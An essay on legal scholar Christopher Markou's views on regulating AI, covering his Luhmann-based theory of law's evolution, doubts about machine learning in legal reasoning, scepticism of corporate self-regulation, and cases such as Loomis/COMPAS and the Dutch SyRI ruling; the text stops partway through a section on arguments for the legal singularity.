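# Christopher Markou's views on regulating artificial intelligence

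## Markou's work and his view of law as an evolving institution

Christopher Markou is a legal scholar who studies how artificial intelligence affects law and how law should govern artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate from Cambridge in 2018, supervised by the law professor Simon Deakin, according to his profile at Aston University, where he later worked. He also held a Leverhulme fellowship and a lectureship at Cambridge and directed a master's programme on AI, law and society at King's College London, according to Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative. He and Deakin edited *Is Law Computable?* (Markou and Deakin, 2020), a book of essays on automated law in which they asked what happens to a legal system's authority when computers take over parts of its work, and whether anyone should build such systems. He is now at the University of Nottingham's School of Law and is also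 affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, according to his June 2026 working paper, *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026).

Markou distrusts self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules without binding law. He wants people to be able to challenge the choices inside automated systems, in court and through democratic politics. Both positions rest on a theory of what law is and how it changes, much of which he developed with Deakin. Its main concepts come from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

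### Expectations, codes and programmes

Markou (2017) gave a plain version of his view that "law evolves" in an article on robot crime, which he wrote for The Conversation as a doctoral student. He described law as a system within society that stabilises people's expectations. Someone who is mugged, for example, expects the state to charge and punish the mugger. In Markou's account, new technology unsettles such expectations, and lawyers then argue over the old concepts until they have an answer. He gave the example of flight, noting that people gave little thought to who owned the sky before the Wright brothers took off.

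Criminal law generally requires a harmful act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). When a robot kills someone, there is a harmful act, but whether there is a guilty mind is in doubt. Markou called this only half a crime. He asked whether lawyers could adapt the existing idea of intent to a machine, perhaps by examining its code, and left the question open.

This account of law takes its structure from Luhmann's theory, which distinguishes two kinds of expectation by how people respond when events disappoint them. People revise cognitive expectations, as when a commuter whose bus comes ten minutes late every day for a month starts leaving home later. They keep normative expectations even when someone violates them. Nobody concludes from a theft that the rule against stealing was mistaken, and the police and the courts treat the theft as a breach. For Luhmann, law exists to maintain normative expectations.

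Luhmann argued that law reproduces itself, a process he called autopoiesis, or self-production. Each legal decision connects to and builds on earlier ones. A judgment cites statutes and past judgments, and later judgments cite it. All of these communications classify conduct as either legal or illegal, a distinction Luhmann called the code of the legal system. A judge cannot decide a case with the code alone. To know whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, the judge also needs doctrines, rules, standards of evidence and procedures, which Luhmann called programmes.

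Law changes through its programmes, the rules that determine what counts as legal or illegal. Judges, legislators and scholars have rewritten most of these rules over the past century, while the distinction between legal and illegal has stayed the same. Events outside law can prompt such changes, but only after someone translates them into legal terms. Markou explains that legislation does this for political demands, contracts for economic transactions, and expert testimony for scientific findings.

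### How a legal category changes

Luhmann's concepts describe how law holds together as a system. In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou (2022) turned to evolutionary theory to explain how law changes. They describe law as adapting to its social surroundings through a cycle of variation, selection and retention, the same cycle that biologists find in natural selection. Disputes create variation because people keep bringing courts facts that no earlier case quite matches. Courts select among the possible readings of the rules, at trial and then on appeal. Precedent and doctrine retain the winning reading for use in later cases. Nobody has to plan the result, and Deakin and Markou call evolution in this sense "blind or mindless".

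In *Ex Machina Lex*, Markou and Deakin (2019) draw their own illustration from how labour law classifies work relationships. The British litigation over Uber is a convenient example. British law gives the fullest protection to "employees", a smaller set of rights such as the minimum wage and paid holiday to a wider class of "workers", and very little to people who run their own businesses. Uber's contracts put its drivers in the last group and described the company as their booking agent. The variation here was that an old set of categories had to be applied to an arrangement in which an app handed out the work.

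Several Uber drivers, including Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed the rights of workers, and an employment tribunal agreed with them in 2016. Uber appealed three times and lost each time, the last in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021. The judges looked beyond the written terms to how the drivers worked in practice. Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. The meaning of "worker" became much clearer, and arguably wider, although Parliament had not changed the statutory definition. Tribunals now consider the judgment when couriers or cleaners who work through an app bring similar claims.

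This sort of case also shows what Markou and Deakin mean by the "reflexivity" of legal knowledge, one of two features of legal reasoning that they think machine learning cannot accommodate. A program that learns to recognise cats can be checked against an independent fact, because the animal in the photograph is a cat whatever anyone decides. No such fact determined whether an Uber driver was a worker. The courts created the answer when they applied the category, and their answer then became part of the material for the next case. The second feature is incompleteness. Legal rules do not fully settle how they apply to the unstructured facts of economic and social life, so somebody has to extend them.

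The account fits some legal systems better than others. Binding precedent is a feature of the common law of England, the United States and countries with related traditions. A theory that treats precedent as the means of retention needs adjusting for France or Germany, where codes and scholarly doctrine play a larger part in it. Other parts of *Is Law Computable?* are similarly narrow. Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar, discusses law there without specifying which country's law he means, and relies on *stare decisis*, the rule that courts follow earlier decisions. Continental Europe has a long history of jurists who thought legal knowledge could be calculated, so it matters which tradition a critic of computable law is discussing.

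In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) trace the ambition to reduce law to calculation to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who tried an axiomatic method on Roman law in 1669 and hoped that people in dispute would one day say "Let us calculate". Their evolutionary model can also cover codified systems if doctrine takes over the role of precedent, but it fits legislation less well. A parliament that passes a statute on AI is acting deliberately, and calling the statute one more variation for the courts to deal with understates how much it settles by itself.

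### What machine learning can and cannot capture

The modern form of Leibniz's hope is the legal singularity, a predicted legal order in which computers resolve practically any legal question instantly and legal uncertainty disappears. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who also runs a legal technology business, introduced the term in 2016 and expected more data and better pattern recognition to bring it about. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Lex Ex Machina*, an account of a 2019 conference in Cambridge, describes law in this state as a perpetual equilibrium between facts and norms. If law works by variation and selection, such an equilibrium would mean that it had stopped evolving.

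Deakin and Markou read Alarie's forecast as a proposal to stop using legal reasoning to settle disputes. They grant that legal decisions are in some sense algorithmic, since a judge follows defined steps to reach a result. But they object that the forecast treats judgments as outputs of fixed and unambiguous rules, produced in a social vacuum. Two years later they gave a more technical reason for doubt, based on a comparison with how neural networks learn.

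Backpropagation is the standard procedure for training such networks. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures how far the prediction fell from the known answer. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each internal number, or weight, contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

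In machine learning, errors shrink after many repetitions of training. Deakin and Markou think appeals and repeated litigation reduce errors in law in a similar way. When a trial judge gets something wrong, a higher court corrects it, and the correction spreads to later cases. They call this the backpropagation function of law, and they think machine learning can model it because machine learning is a version of the same process.

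They use "forward-propagation" to describe the other half of legal reasoning, which extends existing concepts to new facts and can break with precedent while applying it. The term is a little misleading, because forward propagation in a neural network is just the routine passage from input to output and involves no novelty. The Supreme Court's Uber judgment is a fair example of the legal process, since the court used existing concepts to reach a new result about app-based work. They think law can do this because it uses natural language, whose words can be extended to things their first users never imagined.

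In joint work in 2022, Markou argued that machine learning was "unlikely" to capture such forward-looking reasoning well, though it might help scholars understand legal change over the long run. Legal technology companies, by contrast, sell predictions of the next case. By 2026, writing alone, Markou had moved to the stronger claim that machine learning "cannot capture" forward-propagation. He attributed the gap to a difference in the kind of operation, not to a technical lag.

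Markou makes a good argument that a model's accuracy in predicting outcomes shows it has learned the pattern of past decisions, but not how it would do on a case that changes the doctrine. Alarie and his co-author Abdi Aidid, for example, report accuracy above 90 per cent for predictions under one doctrine of US tax law. Cases that change the doctrine are rare, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still score well.

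Markou takes a related point from Reuben Binns, whose 2020 article compared human and machine legal judgement. A new precedent can contradict and supersede an old one, whereas in machine learning, as Markou quotes him, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Suppose a model has learned from 1,000 rulings, 900 of which treat a certain kind of driver as self-employed, and the highest court then decides the other way. The 900 rulings immediately lose their authority on that point for lawyers, but if the model counts each ruling as one example, 900 of its 1,001 examples, or about 90 per cent, still support the old rule.

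Engineers can work around this by giving the new judgment more weight, removing the old ones or retraining the model. A user of a language model can also include the new judgment in the prompt and tell the model to follow it. Binns therefore identified a real weakness of one design more than a limit on computers in general. But someone still has to decide whether the new judgment overrules the earlier cases or merely adds to them, which is a legal decision and often a disputed one.

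Language models also raise doubts about forward-propagation itself. Deakin and Markou published their article in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, and chiefly had in mind systems that sorted cases and forecast results. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, distinguish several lines of research. Work on expert systems aimed to transfer human interpretations accurately into a knowledge base, and work on argumentation represented how interpretive arguments support and attack one another. Research on machine learning has focused on generating interpretive material automatically. This last ability is close to the one that Deakin and Markou argued machines could not have. If the power to extend a concept lies in natural language, it would be odd for a system trained on enormous quantities of natural language to lack it. A current model given a new working arrangement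 will set out the precedents, distinguish some and stretch others.

How well a model can make legal arguments is an empirical question, and it is hard to test. A model that argues correctly for the Uber drivers today was probably trained on the Supreme Court's judgment. A fair test would need questions that no court had answered when the model's training ended, and experienced lawyers to mark the arguments without knowing who or what wrote them. Even then, agreement with the eventual ruling would be an imperfect measure, because good lawyers disagree on truly open questions. Still, the evolutionary theory does not establish a claim as strong as the "cannot" of 2026, and the "unlikely" of 2022 described an earlier kind of machine.

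At the end of the 2026 paper, Markou considers the reply that computers will do tomorrow what they cannot do today. He calls it "probably right in some form" and says his argument does not depend on denying it. This is a considerable shift from *Ex Machina Lex*, where he and Deakin called the functionally complete legal system a mirage. It is also in tension with his remark earlier in the 2026 paper that the gap is not a technical lag. The most charitable reading is that he now cares less about whether a machine can produce a good legal argument than about what makes an argument law.

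Reflexivity is a better defence here than forward-propagation. Even a brilliant brief for the Uber drivers would have changed nobody's rights until a court adopted it and other courts followed, and the same is true of a language model's output. But this defence also has a gap. A state could decide that a machine's rulings count as decisions and that later rulings must build on them, and it is not obvious why the resulting chain would not be law under Luhmann's definition. Markou's answer is the idea of engineered autopoiesis, a system that keeps the vocabulary of law but replaces argument and revision with computational control. Whether that answer works depends on how automation affects the programmes and the people who would otherwise argue about them.

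### Why rules for AI should stay revisable

Markou, crediting his work with Deakin, calls legal uncertainty a condition of legal evolution, the medium through which legal categories adapt to a changing society. On this account, removing every open question from the law would also remove the places where it can change.

Rules for AI must therefore stay open to revision. If a statute requires developers to carry out "reasonable" safety tests, a court can hold them five years later to methods that didn't exist when the statute passed. A statute that lists the tests by name is easier to comply with but goes out of date sooner. Software that applies a rule automatically is even less flexible, because it runs the same way until its owner changes it, however good the objections of the people it affects.

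Vagueness is not good in itself. A speed limit, for example, is better as a number, and Markou's theory does not specify how much uncertainty the law needs. Uncertainty also costs money. A large developer can pay for legal advice on an open-ended duty more easily than a small one can, and more easily than a member of the public can pay to enforce it. Markou accepts that existing legal systems are expensive, slow and unequally accessible, and that the harm falls mostly on those least able to bear it.

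Law will not necessarily evolve in a good direction. It adapts to its surroundings through a blind process, and Markou counts lobbying among the pressures on it. A company that expects to lose a case can also settle before a judge can set a precedent against it. In a 2017 article, Markou was fairly optimistic, writing that law had met new technologies before and "got there in the end". Two years later, Markou and Deakin warned that no principle of social organisation guarantees that the rule of law will survive the technological changes under way, and that keeping a boundary between law and technology was an urgent task that might fail.

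The later view suits the theory better. Variation reaches a court only if somebody can bring a case, and the Uber drivers had three advantages: a tribunal with power over the company, a contract they could read, and daily knowledge of how the app treated them. Someone denied a benefit by a scoring system may have none of these.

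## Why he does not trust technology companies to set the rules

Markou ended a February 2017 article for The Conversation, about whether robots should have rights, by complaining that "we as a society have made no real democratic decisions about technology". In his account, companies release new products and everyone else has to adapt or fall behind, which he called a democratic deficit. He suggested asking whether people want the future that Silicon Valley wants for them before turning to laws and policy proposals.

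He was responding to the European Parliament, whose legal affairs committee had voted 17 to 2 the month before to begin drafting rules on AI and robotics. The draft proposed a European agency for the field, a register of the most advanced robots, and a requirement that companies insure against harm caused by their robots. It also raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for the most sophisticated systems. Markou compared this to the legal personhood of companies, which lets them sue and be sued.

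Markou called the proposals only a start. He thought lawmakers had barely begun to see the problems, and he wondered whether they were applying old legal ideas to new problems. Proposing a register and an insurance scheme also assumes that the robots will arrive, and he wanted people to decide that for themselves.

Electronic personhood could have helped manufacturers. If the robot were liable, its victims might have a claim against a machine with no money, while the company that built it escaped liability. Markou did not make this point in February, but he wrote in his April article on robot crime that a company that builds an autonomous machine has a corresponding legal duty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 likewise places its duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems, and does not make the systems legal persons.

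The claim that there have been no real democratic decisions is too strong. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, and the British Parliament has regulated embryo research since 1990. Settling what a society wants before drafting any rules is also a problem, because it leaves companies free to make choices about AI in the meantime. Markou argued in the same article that such choices narrow the ones available later.

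### What he has said about companies

*Keeping the world at arm's length*, an earlier essay that Markou wrote at New Year 2016, gives a better idea of the kind of decision he had in mind. It describes how Amish communities in the United States choose which technologies to allow. Each community has a code of conduct, the *Ordnung*. Members ask whether a device fits their values and whether it will help them stay separate from the outside world. When Pennsylvania required dairy farmers to install electric coolers, the Amish ran theirs on diesel generators. They refused to let anyone collect milk on Sundays, and the state eventually agreed to two collections on Saturdays.

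Markou plainly did not expect the same restraint from the companies that stand to profit from robot workers. He wrote that "titans of industry" would not ask who benefits from a technology or how it will change people. He said the same of governments afraid of seeming hostile to innovation and of individuals who take up new devices uncritically.

Markou seems to have published no extended critique of self-regulation, such as company ethics boards or voluntary codes, so his scepticism is mostly implied by his other arguments. In a May 2017 article on Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, he warned that if people do not ask good questions early, "they'll be answered for us". Deakin and Markou ended the introduction to their 2020 book by hoping that it would inspire readers to "challenge the orthodoxy of Big Tech". They quoted Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum on the gap between the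 harm automated systems do to society and what private companies gain from them.

The Amish also regulate themselves, but the people who write an *Ordnung* have to live under it. A technology company's rules mostly affect its users, its workers and people who have never dealt with it. If the rules are too lax, the company keeps the profit and others bear much of the harm.

### Private rules on platforms

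Markou gave this distrust a firmer basis in his 2026 paper. One of his examples is platforms such as social networks, where private rule-making is already fully established. Suppose someone sells handbags on an online marketplace. Software scans the listings, classifies one as counterfeit and suspends the seller's account, perhaps within seconds. A single automated process has detected the offence, decided the case and enforced the decision. In a public legal system, the police, a court and a bailiff would do these jobs separately, and the seller could object at each stage.

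The seller can usually appeal, but the appeal goes to the same company, typically through the same technical system. If the form offers five grounds of appeal and the seller's complaint is a sixth, the seller has no way to enter it. Markou adds that users adapt to what they expect the software to punish, so some conflicts never become visible.

Public bodies automate decisions too, but they generally have to give reasons, and courts can review their decisions. Markou thinks these requirements slow automation down and expose its drawbacks. A platform's obligations to its users come mainly from a contract that the platform wrote. He therefore treats platforms as a preview of the legal singularity, which would bring the same design into courts and public agencies.

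Decentralised finance goes further, using programs called smart contracts to carry out transactions automatically. A smart contract might sell a borrower's collateral as soon as its price falls below a set level, and the borrower would have no one to tell if the price data was wrong. Markou cites the legal scholar John Paterson, who argues that such contracts are meant to make enforcement by courts and governments unnecessary.

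Meta's Oversight Board is an exception to this picture of appeals. Schuett notes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that it makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta created the board and funds it through a trust, but has committed to following its rulings on particular posts. However, the board hears only a tiny share of disputes, and its recommendations on general policy are advisory, so a user can get a post restored without any change to the software that removed it.

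Legislation has changed more. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required most platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. It also lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Markou's description therefore fits Europe less well than the United States. But the improvement came from binding law, which supports his view that platforms would not have gone as far on their own.

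### Public bodies and their suppliers

Private rule-making also reaches people through the state, when public bodies buy automated systems. For example, a council might buy software that scores benefit claims for fraud, and send every claim that scores above 70 out of 100 to its investigators. People chose that threshold and the data behind the score. If officials had written the same rule into a regulation, elected representatives could have debated it, but here it may be a setting in a supplier's product.

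Markou argues that software moves discretion over such decisions to the people who select the data, set the thresholds and decide how to treat exceptions, rather than removing it. The decisive choices then happen in procurement, vendor contracts and data-sharing agreements, which democratic institutions are poorly equipped to supervise. Courts that use commercial risk scores, as in the Wisconsin case *State v Loomis*, face the same difficulty. Markou accepts that access to the courts is also unequal, but he thinks access to procurement and vendor relationships is even more unequal.

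A system also becomes harder to remove the longer it runs. Staff organise their work around its scores, and it generates data that seem to justify keeping it. Suppose the council's investigators find fraud in 20 of 100 high-scoring claims but never check 100 claims picked at random. The software looks useful, but the random claims might also have contained 20 frauds. To replace it, the council would have to run a new tender, move its records, retrain its staff and test the new system. Markou argues that a disagreement about what the law means has then turned into a question about infrastructure spending, with law becoming "hostage to procurement".

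He gives no figures for these costs, and the comparison with changing a rule is less clear than he suggests. Amending a statute can take years, while a supplier can change a threshold in an afternoon. That flexibility is also a worry, because claimants may never hear of the change. A careful council could write its contract so that it can inspect and alter the settings, and a ministry that builds its own software can hide political choices in the code as easily as a company can. The procurement argument is therefore about unaccountable design, whoever does it. Companies bring the further problems of commercial secrecy and an interest in having the contract renewed. Markou's remedy is to put such design choices under public control.

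### Limits that come from inside

Markou explains why this matters constitutionally by drawing on societal constitutionalism, a theory that the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner developed, later with Angelo Golia Jr. Political constitutions traditionally limit the state. Teubner argues that other parts of society, such as the economy, science and the media, also need limits because they can expand until they override the rest. His main example is the global economy. On a small scale, the economy overrides science when a university drops a field of research because it earns too little.

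In Teubner's theory, each part of society develops these limits for itself, rather than having a single sovereign impose them. Teubner calls them constitutional fragments. Markou applies the theory to computation, which he thinks could subordinate law to its requirements of measurement, prediction and continuous execution. He values the separation between law and other systems because a complex society needs different ways of dealing with different problems.

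Markou concedes that computation is not a social system in Luhmann's sense, because it has no code of its own equivalent to the economy's code of having or not having. He describes it instead as an organising logic that runs through many systems. But the theory relies on the dominating system to restrain itself, and a logic cannot do that. The restraint would have to come from the organisations that build and use the technology, many of which are companies seeking profit. Teubner's original worry about the economy may apply better to them.

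Teubner's theory that powerful systems should develop limits on themselves is also uncomfortably close to self-regulation, and a technology company could cite it in defence of its ethics board. Markou does not discuss this overlap, but his paper contains the basis for an answer. He wants law to become stronger at the same time as the dominating system limits itself, and he wants people to be able to challenge an automated system through procedures that its operator does not control. On this reading, a company may design its own limits as long as somebody outside the company can enforce them.

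A practical test is whether the company can drop the limit when it becomes inconvenient. Scientists sit on research ethics committees, but in many countries they cannot legally start a drug trial without a committee's approval. Google's advisory council on AI ethics had no such legal backing. Google announced it in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested about its membership. A former member of the council, writing for the trade association techUK (2021), called the whole era of self-regulation a disappointment and said companies had seemed unable or reluctant to solve their ethical problems.

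### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for letting companies set the rules is that they know the technology and can revise their rules as it changes. An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes this case using a paper by Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University. Gavoor argues that legislation moves slowly and its technical definitions become outdated, so regulators swing between doing too much and too little. Companies also have a selfish reason to make the rules work, since effective self-regulation reduces the threat of government intervention.

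Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues more modestly that legislation is necessary but other institutions have to respond faster than it can. That is compatible with most of what Markou says. City Journal goes further, arguing that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI. It cites aviation as an example, saying that the Federal Aviation Administration came about 50 years after the Wright brothers. But Congress had already passed a law in 1926 to license pilots and certify aircraft, partly because the industry asked for it.

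Industry's greater knowledge can also be a reason not to let it set the rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* describes how governments can become dependent on an industry and come under pressure to leave decisions to it. Companies can also choose the most lenient jurisdiction. Governments that lack expertise could hire more experts, but they have much less reason to do so if industry sets the rules. Strine (2025) reviews how corporations profited from earlier transformative technologies, concludes that AI still needs external regulation, and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

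City Journal's preferred model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA is backed by binding federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions, and brokers can then go to court. Unlike a voluntary code, this arrangement comes fairly close to meeting Markou's demand for a way to appeal to someone outside the operator.

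The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a current test of the voluntary approach. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

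Markou does not appear to have commented on the accord, so any judgment of it based on his work is an inference. The timetable supports Gavoor's point about speed, since few legislatures could get from signature to working auditors in three months. Outside auditors are also a real improvement on an advisory council. But the companies are due to hire the auditors before the minimum standards are ready, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment without breaking the law.

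American public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a separate body to inspect the auditors. No comparable law covers AI auditors under the accord. Even a good audit would address only part of Markou's concerns. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety controls, but a voluntary agreement gives the people affected by a system no new right to challenge it and no say in whether the company should build it.

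## What automated decisions do to the rule of law

Eric Loomis challenged a private company's risk score in court and lost. Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report for his sentencing hearing included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime.

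COMPAS takes information from an offender's file and an interview, compares it with data on similar people, and produces scores from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores should not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

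Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and check 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as how often the police had arrested him, but he could not see how the program weighed the answers. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports that contain scores must carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was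 "a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

### Secrecy and bias

Markou wrote about the case for The Conversation in 2017. He wrote that the Supreme Court "convicted" Loomis, though it had only reviewed the sentence. His main objection was that neither Loomis nor his lawyers could examine or challenge the method behind the score. He called this the "black boxing" of the legal system, which in his view depends on transparency and the ability to review decisions. He thought an open-source, reviewable version of COMPAS would be an improvement, but wanted higher standards in the justice system before it handed any responsibility to algorithms.

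He also asked how anyone could know that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The question is fair, because the judge had already seen the score and gave his assurance later, at a hearing about whether his own sentence should stand.

Markou's evidence of bias came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. The main comparison in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants over two years. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

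Northpointe replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things.

Unless a program predicts perfectly, it cannot have both equal reliability and equal error rates across groups that reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 40 out of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 50 who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is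 27 per cent of the 60 who do not reoffend.

The data had problems too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. The mistake barely affected the error rates in dispute. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, and the police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that if both groups actually offended at the same rate, the disparities could be larger than ProPublica measured.

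An open version of COMPAS would have let Loomis dispute the weights and let researchers check them. But somebody would still have to choose which kind of fairness a court should want, and publishing the code would only make that choice visible.

### What an accurate score would still change

By 2026 Markou was arguing that even if a future system were accurate, transparent and well designed, it would still change what counts as a good reason for a sentence. Judges normally defend a sentence by pointing to the law, the facts and what is proportionate to the crime. When the file includes the system's score, they can also point to a validated statistical baseline. Markou calls this "a substitute currency of legitimacy".

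Suppose a judge thinks probation is right for a defendant who scored nine out of ten. She can order it, but if he commits another crime, people will ask why she ignored the score. She will never face that question if she sends him to prison. The score therefore changes which decisions need explaining, although no rule makes it binding. Markou says he is concerned with which reasons look professionally defensible to colleagues and appeal courts, not with a cognitive bias.

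The Loomis judgment gives this some support. Sentencing has several purposes, including deterrence and retribution, and a prediction of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. For this reason, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. If only one of these purposes has a numerical score, judges may start to give it more weight.

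But judges were predicting future crimes long before COMPAS. The judge who sentenced Loomis also relied on Loomis's history under supervision. A judge's hunch can be less accurate than a score and harder to check. Markou offers no evidence that judges' reasons for their sentences changed after courts adopted scores. Such a change is plausible but not yet proven, and researchers could test for it by comparing the reasons judges gave before and after.

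### The four mechanisms

Markou thinks the same thing is happening well beyond sentencing. He describes four mechanisms that together produce "engineered autopoiesis", his term for control by software that still uses legal language.

Markou calls the first "upstream selectivity", meaning that software settles what is relevant before a case reaches anyone who could argue about it. Britain's Universal Credit, which he does not discuss, is a good example. The system calculates this benefit from the pay a claimant receives in each monthly period. When a payday fell on a weekend, some employers paid early, so two months' wages landed in one period and the system treated the claimant as having earned double. An official could confirm that the figures were correct, but the process left out the argument about whether they were the right figures to use. Four single mothers eventually made that argument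 in court and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

Predictions also shape what people do before any legal decision, which Markou calls anticipatory observation. Suppose a program gives a worker a 20 per cent chance of winning a claim, and her lawyer turns the case down. If every firm uses the same program, no court will hear her argument, and the next version of the program will learn from a record without it. The law loses some of the disputes through which it evolves. Markou accepts that people have always tried to anticipate legal decisions, but in his view a program's forecast, unlike doctrine, has not gone through argument. Lawyers also disagree with one another, so a client turned away by one can try another.

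Markou's third mechanism is interface-mediated coupling, in which the interface limits how somebody can object. Courts traditionally learn about the world through pleadings and testimony, in which people can describe a problem in their own words. Scores, dashboards and standard forms are increasingly replacing these, and the people who design them decide who can ask for a review and on what grounds. Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer about his arrests, but he had no practical way to argue that the program gave arrests too much weight. This mechanism overlaps with upstream selectivity, which limits which facts count, and Markou does not separate the two very sharply.

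The last mechanism, temporal compression, shortens the time between detecting a problem and acting on it. If a benefits office stops a payment as soon as its software finds a mismatch, the claimant has to argue her case while she is short of money. She loses the time in which an official would have had to give reasons and she could have answered them.

In a more theoretical argument about time, Markou says that when someone violates a normative expectation, a legal system uses trials and appeals to reaffirm or revise the rule. A system that continuously updates its instructions has no such stage. If software reset a speed limit every hour according to how fast people were driving, a speeding driver would be a data point for the next update rather than someone who had broken a rule.

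The point applies best to systems that keep changing their own rules or that act before anyone can object. Speed alone does not have this effect; an automatic parking fine arrives quickly, but the rule stays the same and the driver can appeal. Markou says researchers still need to develop ways of tracking these mechanisms, so it is uncertain how far they have already changed the law.

### Where discretion goes

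Supporters of automated law say that it reduces discretion, and with it inconsistency and prejudice. Markou replies that the discretion moves to the people who design the system, as he also says of the software that public bodies buy.

COMPAS shows how many such choices one program can contain. The two sides in the Loomis case could not agree on how the program used gender, because its method was secret. The threshold made a large difference in Broward County. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated risky when ProPublica counted medium and high scores as risky, and three times as likely when it counted only high scores. COMPAS compared Wisconsin defendants with a national sample, and nobody had finished checking whether it worked for Wisconsin. Staff also had to handle exceptions, and the state's corrections department expected them to disagree with the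 program in about 10 per cent of cases.

Markou argues that courts are badly placed to examine such choices, because an appeal usually concerns one decision and a threshold affects thousands. He thinks people with irregular or poorly documented lives suffer most, because their circumstances don't fit the categories. They may get one unfavourable decision after another without being able to show that any was wrong.

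The Dutch case on SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, is a good test of this argument. SyRI combined personal data from public bodies, including records on taxes, benefits and debts, and picked out people for investigation. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods and would not publish the risk model or the indicators, because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

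A group of civil society organisations sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but found the system too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion.

Markou cites SyRI as the leading case on automated welfare decisions but doesn't discuss its reasoning. The ruling partly contradicts him, since the court dealt with the design of a system without seeing the risk model. Secrecy counted against the government in The Hague, while in Wisconsin it led only to a written warning. One reason is that the Dutch organisations challenged the whole scheme, and European human rights law required the government to justify it. Loomis challenged a single sentence and had to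 show that something had gone wrong.

The SyRI case also fits Markou's 2017 position better than his 2026 one. The court's objections left room for a more transparent system with better safeguards. His later argument would apply to that system too, because officials would still have decided what counts as suspicious before any claimant could contest it.

Moving discretion into software can make it easier to examine. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS because Broward County kept the scores and Florida's open-records law gave reporters access to them. There is no comparable record of judges' intuitions. Whether discretion is harder to see in software than in human decisions depends largely on what the law requires officials and companies to disclose.

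### The case for replacing slow law

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie defend the legal singularity in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*. As Markou summarises their argument, existing law serves most people badly. It is slow and inconsistent, and many people can't afford legal advice. Powerful people exploit the uncertainty, so results often depend more on wealth than on who is right. They think that if everyone could get an immediate and reliable answer to a legal question, ordinary people would know their rights and officials would have less room for arbitrary decisions. Judges would keep working and would have better information.

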